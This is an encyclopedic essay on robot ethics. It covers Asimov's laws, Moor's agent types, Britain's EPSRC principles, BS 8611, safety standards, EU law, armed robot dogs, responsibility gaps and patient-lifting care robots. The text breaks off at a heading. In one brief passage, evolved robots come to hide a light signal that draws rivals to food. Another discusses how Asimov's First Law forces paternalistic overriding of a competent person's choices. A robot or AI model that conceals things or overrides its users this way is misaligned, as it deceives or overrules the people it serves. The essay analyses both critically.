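# Robot ethics: moral criteria for building and using robots, and the limits of personalising them

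## What robot ethics covers and where it came from

Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots, and of how robots should behave. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers work on it. It became an academic subject only in the early 2000s, some eighty years after playwrights and novelists began asking the same questions. Much of it concerns which parts of a robot's behaviour should be the same for everybody and which parts its owner or user may change, a decision somebody has to make before the robot reaches a home or workplace.

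A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically on the world. Self-navigating vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars are robots, but chatbots are not, because they don't move anything. Industry uses narrower definitions from the International Organization for Standardization, which the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, uses for its statistics. Under these definitions, an industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator that moves in at least three axes, and a service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, in private or professional use.

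### Three subjects under one name

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) distinguished three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them.

One of his examples is a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital. It could serve patients in the order they arrive, but if a drug runs short in an epidemic, the hospital might prefer a rule that ranks them by need. Whichever rule the robot follows is its built-in ethics. The ethics of designers and users covers the managers who chose the rule and the staff who can now tell an angry family that the machine decided. If a porter kicks the robot, that is a question about how people treat robots.

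Asaro thinks all three are aspects of one problem, which is how to divide responsibility in a system of people and machines. His first priority is preventing harm. He worries most that people will credit robots with moral agency too early and so escape blame for what they do through robots. He would therefore start from legal liability. No moral theory is generally accepted, but courts settle questions of responsibility all the time, and manufacturers are already liable for harm their products cause. He also insists that a designer chose whatever ethical scheme a robot follows. This holds even for a robot that learns, because someone designed the learning method and is responsible for how well it works.

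### Where robots work, and how many there are

Care robots lift patients, remind them to take their medicine or monitor them at night. Companion robots talk to people or take the place of a pet. In transport, Asaro points out that the designers of an automated driver take over the responsibility a human driver has for a dangerous machine. In war, armies have tried to keep a person deciding what to fire at and when, although Asaro judged in 2006 that the technology could already do without one in many systems. He expected robot soldiers to be the hardest case and to bring robot ethics to public attention. At work, robots weld, carry and sort, and the worries are injury, surveillance and lost jobs. Fixed limits and personal wishes probably conflict most often in care, because the person the robot serves may be frail or confused and still have every right to run her own life.

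The best figures on robot numbers are for factories. The International Federation of Robotics puts the number of factory robots in operation at a record 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year. South Korea has 1,066 factory robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152. Shipments of service robots for professional use rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

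Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, are far rarer, but their numbers are rising fast. Makers shipped a little over 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the whole year. Its later figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), put the total for the first nine months at over 38,000.

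These numbers are uncertain. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, describe a Chinese industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in six months, nearly double Counterpoint Research's figure for the world. The two counts presumably use different definitions of a humanoid or a shipment. Few of these robots are in private homes yet. Over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint, with about 19 per cent going to service and guidance work in places such as shops, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses.

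### From the stage to the laboratory

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) and credited his brother Josef with it, as Canning and Dabringer note in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*. It comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers who rise up against the humans who exploit them, so the first robot story was already about how people treat robots. The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov turned to the ethics built into robots. His 1942 story "Runaround" set out the Three Laws of Robotics, which many people still think of first when robot ethics comes up.

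Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, introduced the term "roboethics" in the early 2000s, and the First International Symposium on Roboethics met in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. According to *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots* (Łichocki, Kahn and Billard, 2011), Veruggio dates the beginning of the field from two events, one of which was the World Robot Declaration, a 2004 statement from Fukuoka, Japan, about what the next generation of robots would contribute to society. Researchers did not yet agree on what the field should do. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes in the two days of debate at Sanremo: some participants regarded robotics as purely technical and disclaimed any ethical responsibility, others cared about near-term matters such as compliance with existing conventions, and the rest focused on long-term ones such as the digital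 divide.

EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, then funded a roadmap for roboethics, which Veruggio coordinated. The roadmap came out in 2006 and dealt with the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not the robots' own artificial ethics.

That other half of the subject had meanwhile acquired its own name, machine ethics, and its own researchers. They work on building machines that take moral considerations into account when they act, and they first met to discuss how to do this at a symposium in the United States in 2005. The two fields overlap in cases such as a care robot that weighs a patient's safety against her wishes, but much of machine ethics concerns software with no body, and much of robot ethics concerns machines that do no moral reasoning.

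### Why a ranked list of rules does not settle cases

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Because the laws are few and strictly ranked, they seem to give an answer in every case.

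In Asimov's later story "The Bicentennial Man", bullies order a robot to take itself apart. An article in Scientific American explains why the robot is stuck. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, and the First Law makes no exception here because obeying would injure no human. The Third Law would protect the robot, but it ranks below the Second. The robot cannot defend itself either, because it would have to harm the bullies, which the First Law forbids. Following the laws exactly as ranked therefore leads to an absurd result.

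The Three Laws include no test of who is giving an order or whether that person has the right to give it, so a stranger in the street has the same authority over a robot as the family it lives with. Asaro opens his paper with a related question: if two people give a robot conflicting orders, should it obey the one who owns it, the one with more power, or the one making the more ethical request? If neither order harms anyone, the Three Laws don't provide an answer.

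Asimov also considered weighting the laws instead of ranking them strictly, so that a serious order counts for more than a casual one. Robohub, a robotics website, describes the laws in his early stories as acting like forces of varying strength, which can balance each other. In "Runaround", a robot has a casually worded order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place and an unusually strong drive to preserve itself. It circles at the distance where the two cancel out until the humans find a way to break the deadlock.

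The First Law causes problems even without a conflict. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor observes that a robot that took the law seriously might have to roam the world preventing harm. A robot assistant at home would keep interfering with its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. This is paternalism, the overriding of a competent person's choice for that person's own good, and the First Law requires it. Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways, so their flaws are not much of a criticism of him. People have nonetheless kept writing such lists, from Britain's five principles for roboticists, which place the duties on people, to the "robot constitutions" that some developers now give to AI models that control robots.

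### Four ways for a machine to be moral

Asimov's robots consult their laws before they act, but hardly any real machine has worked that way. Moor's classification of machines makes the difference clear. He calls a machine an ethical impact agent if its operation does people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. A more serious example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

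An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design. A cash machine checks that the customer has the money, pays out the right amount and often caps the daily withdrawal. An aircraft warns its pilot when the ground is near. Neither device contains any representation of honesty or safety, but both behave as they do because their engineers considered those things.

An explicit moral agent (Moor writes "ethical") represents moral considerations and uses them to choose between actions, so it can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor thought robot ethics should aim at machines of this kind. He places full moral agents above them. These agents, of which ordinary adult humans are the standard example, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He did not expect robots to become full moral agents in the foreseeable future. An explicit moral agent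 needs none of those three features. Moor compares it to a chess program, which plays well without being aware of anything, because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it properly.

Suppose a care robot must respect its user's privacy. If an engineer marks the bathroom on the robot's map as a place it never enters, the robot is an implicit ethical agent. It will also stay outside when the user has fallen in there and is calling for help. An explicit ethical agent, which represents privacy and safety as separate considerations and can compare them, might go in to help, but it might also go in when it shouldn't. Explicit agents are more flexible but less predictable, and for many jobs the simpler implicit agent is better.

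Moor adds that being competent to make a decision does not give a robot the authority to make it, a point that applies to every personal setting. Even if a robot were entirely competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. He sees exceptions where the humans in charge are biased or incompetent, and suggests that a robot might have distributed aid more fairly after Hurricane Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans.

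### How values get into a robot

In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach sorted the methods of machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, the programmer starts from principles and writes them in a form the machine can apply to each situation. Asimov's laws are a fictional example. People can read and debate the principles, which is an advantage, but someone still has to define terms such as "harm", and the principles may conflict.

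A bottom-up design starts from behaviour rather than a written principle. The machine learns from examples that people have labelled as right or wrong, from rewards, or by a process that resembles evolution. It may then learn something its makers did not want. In 2009 researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, reported on robots that had evolved over many generations in an arena with a food source and a poison source. The selection rule favoured robots that stayed near the food. The robots gave off light, which attracted others to the food and caused crowding, and over the generations many of them came to give off less light there. Nobody had programmed them to conceal anything, but giving off less light helped them stay near the food.

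Hybrid designs combine fixed principles with learning. For example, designers might specify a list of duties and let the machine learn from experts' judgements how much each duty counts in a particular kind of case. Allen, Smit and Wallach thought this the most promising approach. Asaro agreed that they had improved on earlier work but objected to their goal, which he took to be a general-purpose moral reasoner. He preferred that engineers start with real moral problems in a limited range of tasks, where they can at least say what the robot has to get right.

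### Constraint, default and setting

None of these methods determines who chooses the values. Asaro's example of a nearly harmless robot is the robot vacuum cleaner, which should ideally not swallow jewellery, frighten the cat or trip anyone up. Even this robot involves such choices. For example, a woman might buy one with a camera for her elderly father, who lives alone in a flat with an internal staircase.

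A cleaning robot that always stops at the top of the stairs is following a fixed constraint, a limit set by the designer or the law that the owner cannot change. Defaults are what the robot does until someone changes them, such as cleaning at ten in the morning and sending camera pictures to the phone of whoever registered it. Personal settings are the features a user can adjust, such as the cleaning time or whether the robot enters a bedroom. Defaults have more influence than they appear to, because many people never open the settings menu.

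A robot's owner is the person or body it belongs to, its user is the person it serves, and a bystander is anyone else it affects. If a daughter owns a robot that serves her father, the bystanders include his downstairs neighbour and the nurse who visits him. If he sleeps badly and sets the robot to clean at three in the morning, the noise disturbs the neighbour, even though the setting seemed like a private matter.

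The camera is a harder case because the daughter wants the pictures out of worry for her father, but he may feel watched in his own home, and the nurse never agreed to appear in them. A manufacturer could build the robot to never send pictures, to send them only after the father turns that feature on, or to let the account holder decide. With the last option, the father has no say unless his daughter gives him one.

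## Britain's five principles for roboticists and the rules that followed

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics. The participants produced five principles for anyone who designs, builds or uses a robot. EPSRC put the text online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) published it almost unchanged in a journal as *Principles of robotics*.

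According to Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the funders had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The funders worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Reassuring the public was therefore part of the job from the start, which probably explains why several of the principles amount to a promise that robots will comply with the same laws as other products.

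### Why the principles address people

The group began with Asimov's Three Laws and rejected them, partly for practical reasons. A robot cannot know every way a human might come to harm, and people themselves get confused about what an order means. The group's main objection was that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, as if they were people, when only the humans who design, sell and use robots can be the subjects of a law. Boden and colleagues therefore call robots tools, "albeit very special tools".

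Bryson, a computer scientist, explains the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's laws. A robot is not a responsible party and so cannot commit a killing, but people can refrain from building robots as weapons. It cannot obey in the moral sense either, so people must make it conform to ordinary law. It has no self to protect, so the third principle protects people from badly made robots. The academics at the retreat had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines. They feared, as Asaro had four years earlier, that companies and governments would exploit this by presenting the robot as the party to blame.

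In *Robots are not just tools*, the psychologist Tony Prescott (2017) criticises the principles for assuming that because most robots are tools today, robots must always be tools. He argues that future robots might have psychological capacities of their own, and that people might treat robots as companions whether or not they have such capacities. Bryson replies that a robot is an artefact by definition, and that nobody should make one to which people would owe anything, because robots have owners and owning persons is wrong.

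Prescott may well be right about future robots, but people can be held responsible for what robots do even if robots are more than tools, just as owners are held responsible for what their dogs do.

### What each principle rules out

The first principle is that nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, except for national security. This would rule out an armed sentry robot for shopkeepers, but it wouldn't ban a robot just because somebody could misuse it, since a determined buyer could use almost any robot as a weapon, just as he could a kitchen knife. Most people at the retreat would have preferred no exception, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group accepted that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners give a robot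 "self-defence" capabilities, such as electric shocks for thieves and vandals, so the principle doesn't allow these even though existing law sometimes might.

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, points out that with the exception, this principle mostly repeats European law, which already reserves weapons of war for states and lets private people own some firearms under licence. A stricter rule, such as a ban on armed police robots, would have needed an argument. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, challenges the exception itself, for both security and armed conflict. In a note added in 2023, Bryson says that the principle was in fact meant to keep lethal robots out of policing. She argues that police may kill only in self-defence and that a robot has no self to defend.

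Under the second principle, humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy. One example is a robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. The data may be medically useful, but the person also has a right to privacy and a right to refuse treatment, so the suggested safeguards are time limits on storage and an off-switch. A monitoring robot that its user cannot stop would presumably breach the principle, as would a cleaning robot that sends pictures of an elderly man to his daughter's phone without giving him a say. Owners have duties too, and a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise its use.

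Müller dislikes the phrase about practicability, because nobody is free to obey the law only as far as is practicable. The philosopher Paula Boddington (2017) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that law and fundamental rights set too low a bar in places with stricter rules of their own. British hospitals, for example, work to standards of dignity and person-centred care, and a robot on a ward should meet those as well.

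The third principle is that robots are products, and that designers should use processes that assure the robots' safety and security. A home robot would violate this principle if a stranger could take over its camera by guessing a weak password. Müller notes that some robots, such as those that researchers build and share, are not legally products. Boddington finds the principle redundant for robots that are products, since consumer law already requires products to be safe. She also uses an example to show that a safe product can still do harm.

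Suppose a hospital installs a robot that helps frail patients drink, because dehydration can leave them confused. The robot never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much. But patients who drink more may wet the bed more, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some patients then become incontinent. They seldom recover, and can't leave hospital until someone finds them specialist accommodation. Others fall on the way to the toilet. Testing the robot on its own would not reveal these problems, so Boddington wants makers and hospitals to test it together, on the ward.

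The fourth principle forbids deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users, and requires that a robot's machine nature be transparent. For instance, a manufacturer could not tell the owner of a robot pet that the pet has needs that cost extra to meet. Its drafters found this principle the hardest to word. Prescott doubts that transparency will do much to stop people becoming attached to robots.

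The fifth principle is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. This would rule out an unmarked delivery robot with no traceable owner. In Britain, a public agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, while nobody has to register as the owner of a cat. Those who wrote the principles preferred the car model. Bryson gives the example of a car stuck in the wall of a house. Even if the car is empty, its owner can be traced through the number plate, and the same should be true of a robot.

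Müller's general criticism is that the principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands, so a roboticist may mistake enforceable law for advice, and that they add little to existing law. This seems right. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that participants in a review workshop in Sheffield in April 2016 voted on fourteen proposed amendments and reflections and adopted nine by majority. They agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process. The version printed in 2017 left the principles unchanged, and the more precise rules have come from standards bodies and legislators.

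### BS 8611 and the robot teddy bear

British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporated the principles when it came out in 2016. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), revised the parts that help users identify ethical risks. The standard is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law.

The standard borrows its method from safety engineering. Its 2016 edition defined an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The design team lists the hazards, judges each risk, and decides how to reduce it.

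In *RoboTed* (2020), Alan Winfield, who helped write the principles, and his colleague Katie Winkle worked through the invented example of a robot bear that recognises its child, tells stories, sings and crawls. Its child-minder function lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear remotely.

One hazard of this function is that people will trust it too much. A child may not be able to tell whether her parents are listening through the bear. She might tell it a secret while they are listening, or something she hopes they will hear when they aren't. Winfield and Winkle rate this risk high and propose that the bear announce when the function is on and transmit the parents' own voices instead of using its synthetic one. The other hazard is that parents will come to rely on the bear to mind the child. Winfield and Winkle also rate this risk high, but they find no adequate safeguard and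 recommend removing the function.

Many parents would want the function, and a manufacturer could have offered it as a setting, switched off by default. Winfield and Winkle instead require the bear to be built without it. They are less strict about obsessive play, which they rate a medium risk, and suggest exploring a feature that makes the bear need sleep after a while. A parent could reasonably want to adjust that feature.

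An inspector can check whether the bear announces that the parents are listening, or whether the company deletes recordings as promised. But the ratings that led to those measures are matters of judgement. Winfield and Winkle admit that the process is subjective and that no agreed measure of over-trust exists, and they recommend consulting psychologists and a wide range of users. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, adapted a structured group method from safety engineering to a home-assistance robot to make the search for hazards more systematic. This may help a team miss fewer hazards, but it can't determine how much risk a family may accept for itself.

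### Safety standards for service robots and humanoids

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, deals with more physical matters. The 2014 edition covers robots that do household tasks, physically assist people or carry them, but not toys or medical robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues' *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists hazards named in the standard, including battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong decisions by the robot and people failing to notice it. None of these is specifically ethical, so a care robot could meet the standard and still film its user in the bath.

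In June 2026, the second edition of the ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. It covers both personal and commercial service robots and sets conditions for physical contact with people.

These standards suit humanoids poorly. The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and may fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need power to balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in June 2026 and applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. For homes, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the American standards organisation ASTM, Prather says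 that existing standards also neglect robots' emotional influence and untrained users.

Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research also focuses mostly on physical safety, with fewer studies on cybersecurity, standards or ethics. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026), which summarises a compliance guide, reports that ISO had not yet published any of the five texts on humanoid and legged robots that the guide examined.

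### What the law requires in late 2026

A standard is normally voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. In the European Union, if the Commission has officially recognised a standard for a particular law, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the EU's new Machinery Regulation among the laws related to the ISO 13482 revision, so manufacturers of service robots may eventually be able to rely on the revised standard in this way.

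The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. It already requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and meet basic safety requirements before selling it. The Regulation adds rules for machines that learn. Their control systems must not take them beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Manufacturers must also protect safety software against corruption and allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

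A customer can't waive these duties, and a maker can't escape them by making a dangerous behaviour an optional setting, because the maker has foreseen the uses its settings allow. The Regulation treats anyone else who changes the machine as its manufacturer if the maker did not plan the change and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A care home that reprograms its lifting robots could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. The Regulation exempts people who modify their own machines for private use, although they could still be liable under ordinary liability rules.

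The EU's AI Act applies to robots through its bans and its rules for high-risk AI. The bans, in force since February 2025, cover AI that reads workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and AI that harmfully exploits people's age or disability. The Act also sets many duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As passed in 2024, it counts AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a machine that needs outside approval, and the duties for such products start in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing until August 2028. Changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay the Machinery Regulation, as Le Fil Robotique notes, so a robot maker can't wait for the AI rules before dealing with the machinery ones.

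China is at an earlier stage with humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid standards, with targets of at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The standards would cover subjects including testing, applications and safety governance, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Comments closed on 23 September. The draft is a plan for writing standards, so it does not yet require manufacturers to change their robots.

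### A paintball gun on Spot

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and its AI Act excludes military uses, so limits on armed robots come mainly from weapons law and from the makers themselves.

In February 2021 the New York art collective MSCHF bought a Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics then sold for about $75,000, mounted a paintball gun on its back and let people on the internet take turns driving it around a mock gallery. Boston Dynamics, whose terms of sale forbade customers to use Spot to harm or intimidate people, condemned the project in advance. According to MSCHF, the company offered two more robots free if the group took the gun off. MSCHF refused because it wanted people to imagine what police forces and armies might do with such a machine.

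The first EPSRC principle does not settle this case, because it restricts a robot's primary purpose and a general-purpose robot has none. Boston Dynamics complied, since it did not design Spot as a weapon. MSCHF designed nothing that could kill, and arguably made an artwork.

Robot makers tried to close this gap themselves. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter about general-purpose robots that move well over difficult ground. They promised not to arm these robots or help others do so, to review customers' intended uses where possible, and to explore technical features that would make them harder to arm. They did not object to the existing technologies that states use for defence and policing.

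The pledge has held for what the signatories sell, but it has not kept weapons off robot dogs. US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot in 2023, reportedly a Unitree model. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. Unitree says it does not sell to the military, but even if that is true it may make little difference, because its robots are cheap and anyone can resell them. Companies outside the pledge have gone further. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, let a partner display one with a rifle in 2021, and the humanoid company Foundation openly seeks military work. The pledge did not set up any inspections or penalties. Boston Dynamics seems to have recognised the limits of a voluntary promise, since it later backed a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots.

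A maker can restrict what a buyer does with a robot by choosing its customers, writing conditions into the contract, refusing repairs and updates, or building the robot so that the maker can switch it off remotely. Contract terms generally bind only the first buyer, so the remote switch is by far the most effective of these methods. It is also the hardest to justify, because it gives a private company lasting power over someone else's property. The company could disable a robot for carrying a gun, but it could also disable one for embarrassing the company. If the robot helps a patient out of bed, switching it off in a dispute may harm the patient.

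The case for restricting how buyers use a robot is strongest when bystanders could be seriously injured, because they never agreed to the buyer's plans. A robot carrying a real gun in a public street clearly poses that danger, but one firing paintballs in a closed gallery does not. The paintballs threatened Boston Dynamics' reputation more than anyone's safety. The company was entitled to object and to refuse further service, but shutting the robot down would have been hard to defend.

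### Who answers for the harm

Armed robots that choose their own targets raise a further problem. Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the more it decides for itself, the less they can predict its behaviour. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, as it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that no one can fairly be held responsible. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for such acts, he thinks it would be unethical to send these weapons into battle.

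Philosophers call this the responsibility gap, and it could arise with civilian robots as well. If a care robot learns from its user for two years and then injures her, its designers can say they did not program the behaviour, and her family can say they used the robot as intended.

The fifth principle addresses the practical part of this worry by having someone accept legal responsibility before the robot does anything, and by letting an injured person find out who that is through a register or a searchable licence. The responsible person need not have predicted or controlled the particular act. Similarly, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, and a court may presume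 a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

Sparrow, however, asked who deserves the blame, and a name in a register doesn't settle that. His argument is weaker than it looks, because an officer who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets can be blamed for taking the risk, like a driver who sets off with brakes he knows are faulty. Müller likewise holds that autonomous robots take no ethical responsibility away from humans. The gap remains where everyone took proper care and the harm was still unforeseeable. There may then be no one to blame, as with many accidents, though someone can still be required to pay compensation.

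Naming one responsible person may also not be enough. Müller points out that a manufacturer, a seller and a user can all be liable at once, and Boddington doubts that one person can realistically answer for a hospital-ward robot that takes over parts of several people's jobs. Boden and colleagues had already expected designers and users to share fault when a design problem combines with a user's modification, and they meant the register as a starting point for the injured person.

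Dividing the blame then requires evidence of what the robot did. Winfield and Winkle rate the lack of such evidence as a high risk even for a toy bear, and propose a secure recorder, an "ethical black box", that stores the bear's last few hours of actions on the device. For a robot with personal settings, a few hours may not be enough. If a daughter turned off her father's night-time fall alerts in March and he falls in June, the record also needs to show who changed the setting, when, and what warning the robot gave her.

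## A patient-lifting robot: when care may be given to a machine

Product rules can make a lifting robot safe, but they do not settle whether a robot should lift people at all. Helping a frail person out of bed is heavy, repetitive work, so it looks like a good job for a machine. In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe compared two lifting robots, one that works by itself and one that the nurse wears as a powered suit. She judged the suit ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and suggested that the autonomous robot might have a place in private homes.

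### Care-centred value-sensitive design

Her method is a version of value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for information systems. They reasoned that using a technology promotes some values and undermines others, so designers should identify the values affected before they build anything. Friedman offered thirteen general values, but van Wynsberghe took hers from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another.

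The political theorist Joan Tronto, a leading figure in that tradition, divides care into four phases, each with its own value. Someone has to notice a need (attentiveness), and someone has to accept the job of meeting it (responsibility) and do the work well (competence). The person receiving care then reacts, and the carer learns from the reaction whether the care has worked. Tronto calls this last value responsiveness, and van Wynsberghe calls it reciprocity. Van Wynsberghe argues that the other values in hospital guidelines and mission statements, such as dignity and patient satisfaction, all fall under these four.

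An evaluation begins with the context, because the same values may have different priorities in a hospital ward, a nursing home and a private home. The second component is the practice, such as lifting, bathing or feeding, and the third is the people involved, who may be a nurse and a patient or a patient and her son. The fourth is the type of robot, which may replace the carer, assist her or enhance what she can do. The last is how the four values show up in what people do. The evaluator describes the practice without the robot, then with it, and compares the two. They may then recommend redesigning the robot or changing the rules for using it.

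Van Wynsberghe uses bathing to explain why the first description has to be so detailed. A nurse draws the curtain, chats with the patient, and gets the water temperature right. These moments build trust, and a patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine. An engineer who described the task as "wash the patient" would miss this, and might build a robot that washed patients perfectly but made them less open with the nurse.

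### The same lift with three machines

Van Wynsberghe starts with the mechanical hoist because many nursing homes already use one to lift patients. The nurse works it by remote control and doesn't touch the patient during the lift. She can hardly make eye contact, because the patient hangs quite high and she is watching the remote, so her attention is at least partly on the machine. She and the hoist share responsibility, and the patient trusts the hoist because he trusts the nurse and the institution. The hoist competently controls the angle and speed of the lift, but it has no social competence. Reciprocity depends on the nurse because the hoist cannot perceive how the patient is reacting.

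RI-MAN, a robot from the Japanese research institute Riken, would do the whole lift itself. All four values then depend on the robot, and the patient loses the nurse's touch, gaze and conversation. He may well come to trust RI-MAN, but Van Wynsberghe worries that he will trust it instead of the nurse, who will need his trust later when she asks about his pain.

HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb), made by the Japanese company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton that follows the nurse's movements and carries much of the weight. Attentiveness and reciprocity stay between nurse and patient because they are close enough to see each other's faces. The nurse and the suit share competence and responsibility, since she must learn to use it well and it does part of the lifting. HAL protects her back and restores some of the contact that the hoist removed.

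The case for HAL is convincing, but the case against RI-MAN depends on the nurse being absent during the lift. A nurse who has no remote control to watch could stand beside an autonomous robot, hold the patient's hand and talk to him throughout, which is more than she can do with a hoist. The patient loses that contact only if the nursing home uses the robot as a reason for her to be elsewhere. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) says that a lifting robot can relieve carers and let them concentrate on the emotional side of helping someone move.

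The definition of attentiveness also counts against RI-MAN from the start. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* explains that, for Tronto, an attentive carer must both detect a need and understand it as making a moral claim on her. A robot could register that a patient has winced and slow down without understanding that claim. By this definition, any robot that takes over a whole practice will fall short, however good its sensors are. That conclusion may be right, but it comes from the theory of care and not from evidence about the robot in the comparison.

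### When the patient prefers the machine

Van Wynsberghe later gave more weight to what the patient wants. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015), she and Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguish between activities that people do for an external result, as driving to work normally is, and activities whose point lies largely in doing them, such as an evening with friends. They argue that lifting can be either. If it is transport from bed to wheelchair, the safest and most efficient machine is the best one, but a human being is needed if it is a moment in which a vulnerable person and a carer build trust.

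They regard both descriptions as legitimate, and think further analysis will not always settle a disagreement between a patient and her carers about which is right. So they would leave the choice to the patient. One woman may want a machine that lets her get up when she likes without waiting for anybody, while another may refuse it even if it is safer than a nurse.

Whether a robot or a person does the lifting is then a personal setting, while the safe limits on speed and force remain fixed constraints. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe point out that a nursing home has many residents and staff to organise, so it cannot grant every preference. They add, with an example from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, that a lifting robot should not drop a competent patient over a balcony because he asks it to, though a human helper would face the same limit. If homes buy robots to save wages, residents who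 want a person may find nobody available, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe want governments to keep the human option open.

Sometimes engineers can separate the two sides of an activity. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine to test it for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe designed an imaginary robot, the "wee-bot", for this job. It drives to the patient's room but goes no further until the nurse confirms that she is there. It collects the sample from the toilet and returns to the nurse, who decides whether it should take the sample to the laboratory or analyse it itself. The robot takes over the dangerous part, but the nurse still sees the child and remains responsible for the result.

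Lifting is harder to split up in this way, because the patient's body is in the robot's arms for the whole of it.

### Lost contact, handling and surveillance

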